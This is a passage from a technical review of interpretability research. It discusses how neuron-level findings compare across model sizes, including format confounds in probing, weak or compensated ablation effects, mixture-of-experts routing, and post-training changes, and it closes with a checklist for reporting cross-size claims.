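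One study compared the most important neurons when a model had to write an answer with those for multiple-choice questions on the same kind of content. On average, two samples shared 61% of their top neurons when both required written answers, 67% when both were multiple choice, and only 35% when the formats differed. A probe trained on multiple-choice questions about medicine could therefore find neurons for multiple choice as well as for medicine. This could distort a comparison between model sizes, because small models may do no better than guessing on multiple-choice questions.

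Zhou and colleagues also removed half the expert neurons from Qwen3-30B-A3B, keeping those most important across eleven kinds of text. The pruned model scored 4% on MBPP, a set of Python programming problems. When they chose the neurons using only the five kinds of text that required written answers, it scored 66.8%. Both versions removed the same number of neurons from the same model, so which neurons count as important depends on the dataset as well as the model.

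### Weak ablation effects

Ablating a French neuron did far less damage in Pythia 6.9B than in Pythia 70M, yet French is surely no less important to the larger model. Dilution and duplicate neurons are possible explanations, but the rest of the network may also compensate for the damage. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that ablating one attention layer during factual recall increased the effect of another. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation for single attention heads in several models, but it was imperfect and varied from head to head, so no fixed correction can convert an ablation effect into a measure of importance. Both results concern attention, and compensation for a single feed-forward neuron may differ.

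*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the capacity to compensate is always present, and that each ablation tests it at only one strength. Setting a neuron to zero is a large change if its activation was 4 and a small one if it was 0.5, so the same procedure can be a much stronger intervention in one model than in another. Shifting the activation by several amounts would make the comparison fairer. The paper's evidence comes from GPT-2 small and four instruction-tuned models from different families, so it can't show whether larger models compensate more.

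A weak effect from ablating a neuron is least informative for compound words, which share neurons, and for facts about people, which may have backup neurons. It is more informative if a researcher ablates every neuron that probing can find, though the feature may still be represented elsewhere.

Arora and colleagues show why groups of neurons are more informative than single neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, they needed only about 200 neurons (counting a neuron separately at each token position) to account almost fully for subject–verb agreement, though any one of the 200 might have seemed unimportant by itself. The model kept its preference for the correct verb form when they fixed all the other feed-forward neurons at their average values, and lost it when they fixed these 200 instead.

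### Mixture-of-experts and frontier models

The comparison of Rosetta neurons covers models up to about 30 billion parameters, and the original probing study covers models up to 6.9 billion. Both used dense models without post-training. Frontier models are larger, and many use expert routing, gated activations and extensive post-training. No one appears to have compared neurons across several sizes of one mixture-of-experts family.

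Expert routing makes even the difference in size between models ambiguous. DeepSeek-V3, an open model from 2024 with 671 billion parameters, has about 30 million neurons, roughly fifteen times as many as the largest models in the Rosetta study. If the power law held that far, DeepSeek-V3 would have four to seven times as many Rosetta neurons as those models, and their share of all neurons would be 26% to 44% as large. However, the router sends each token to only 8 of the 256 routed experts in a layer, so only about 1.1 million neurons run on each token, fewer than in the largest dense models studied. Nobody knows whether the power law follows the total number of neurons, the number that run on each token, or neither.

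The share of experts in use may be a better guide than either count. Herbst and colleagues found cleaner neurons in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6% of its experts on each token, than in Mixtral 8x7B, which uses 25%. They expected their findings to hold for DeepSeek-V3 but didn't have enough memory to test it, and its share of about 3% is outside the range they studied. Comparisons across families are also unreliable. In *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization*, mixture-of-experts models generally separated personalised features better than dense ones, but Mixtral did worse than a Llama model with a similar number of active parameters.

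Zhou and colleagues provide the best evidence that neurons specialise by subject in newer mixture-of-experts models, with up to 35 billion parameters. They identified the 6.25% of neurons in each layer that were most important for each subject, such as mathematics, medicine or code. Two samples of the same subject shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples of different subjects shared 15% to 24%. The difference persisted after they adjusted for how often the router used each expert. However, a neuron can contribute a great deal to mathematics and also respond to many other things, so its importance to a subject does not show that it is selective for that subject.

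They also found that individual experts usually served several subjects. To find the counterpart of a small dense model's Python neuron, a researcher would therefore have to search all the experts. The researcher would also have to decide how to treat tokens that are not routed to a neuron's expert, since the neuron never runs on them.

Gated activations seem to be less of an obstacle. The Rosetta trend held in Qwen2.5, and small groups of neurons controlled verb agreement in Llama 3.1, though both models use gated activations. But a gated neuron can take large negative values as well as large positive ones, so a list of its highest activations may miss half of what it does.

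Post-training appears to change neurons mostly in its first stage, supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example responses. Zhou and colleagues ranked neurons by importance before and after each stage in two model families. The median correlation between the two rankings was 0.97 in OLMoE and 0.85 in Instella for supervised fine-tuning, and above 0.99 for later stages. Results from a base model may therefore need rechecking after supervised fine-tuning, but probably less so after later stages. The few neurons that matter for one feature could still change even when the correlation over all neurons is high.

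### What a cross-size claim should report

- The total number of neurons in each model, the number that run on each token, and the shape of the layers
- How much text each model was trained on, which stages of post-training it has had, and how many random seeds the result covers
- How the researcher matched neurons between models, with the correlation over broad text as well as the top examples
- Precision and recall on examples that played no part in choosing the neuron, including close alternatives such as TypeScript for JavaScript
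- Results for both broad and narrow labels, in the same text format for every model
- The effect of ablating or shifting groups of different sizes, with the change in loss on text with and without the feature
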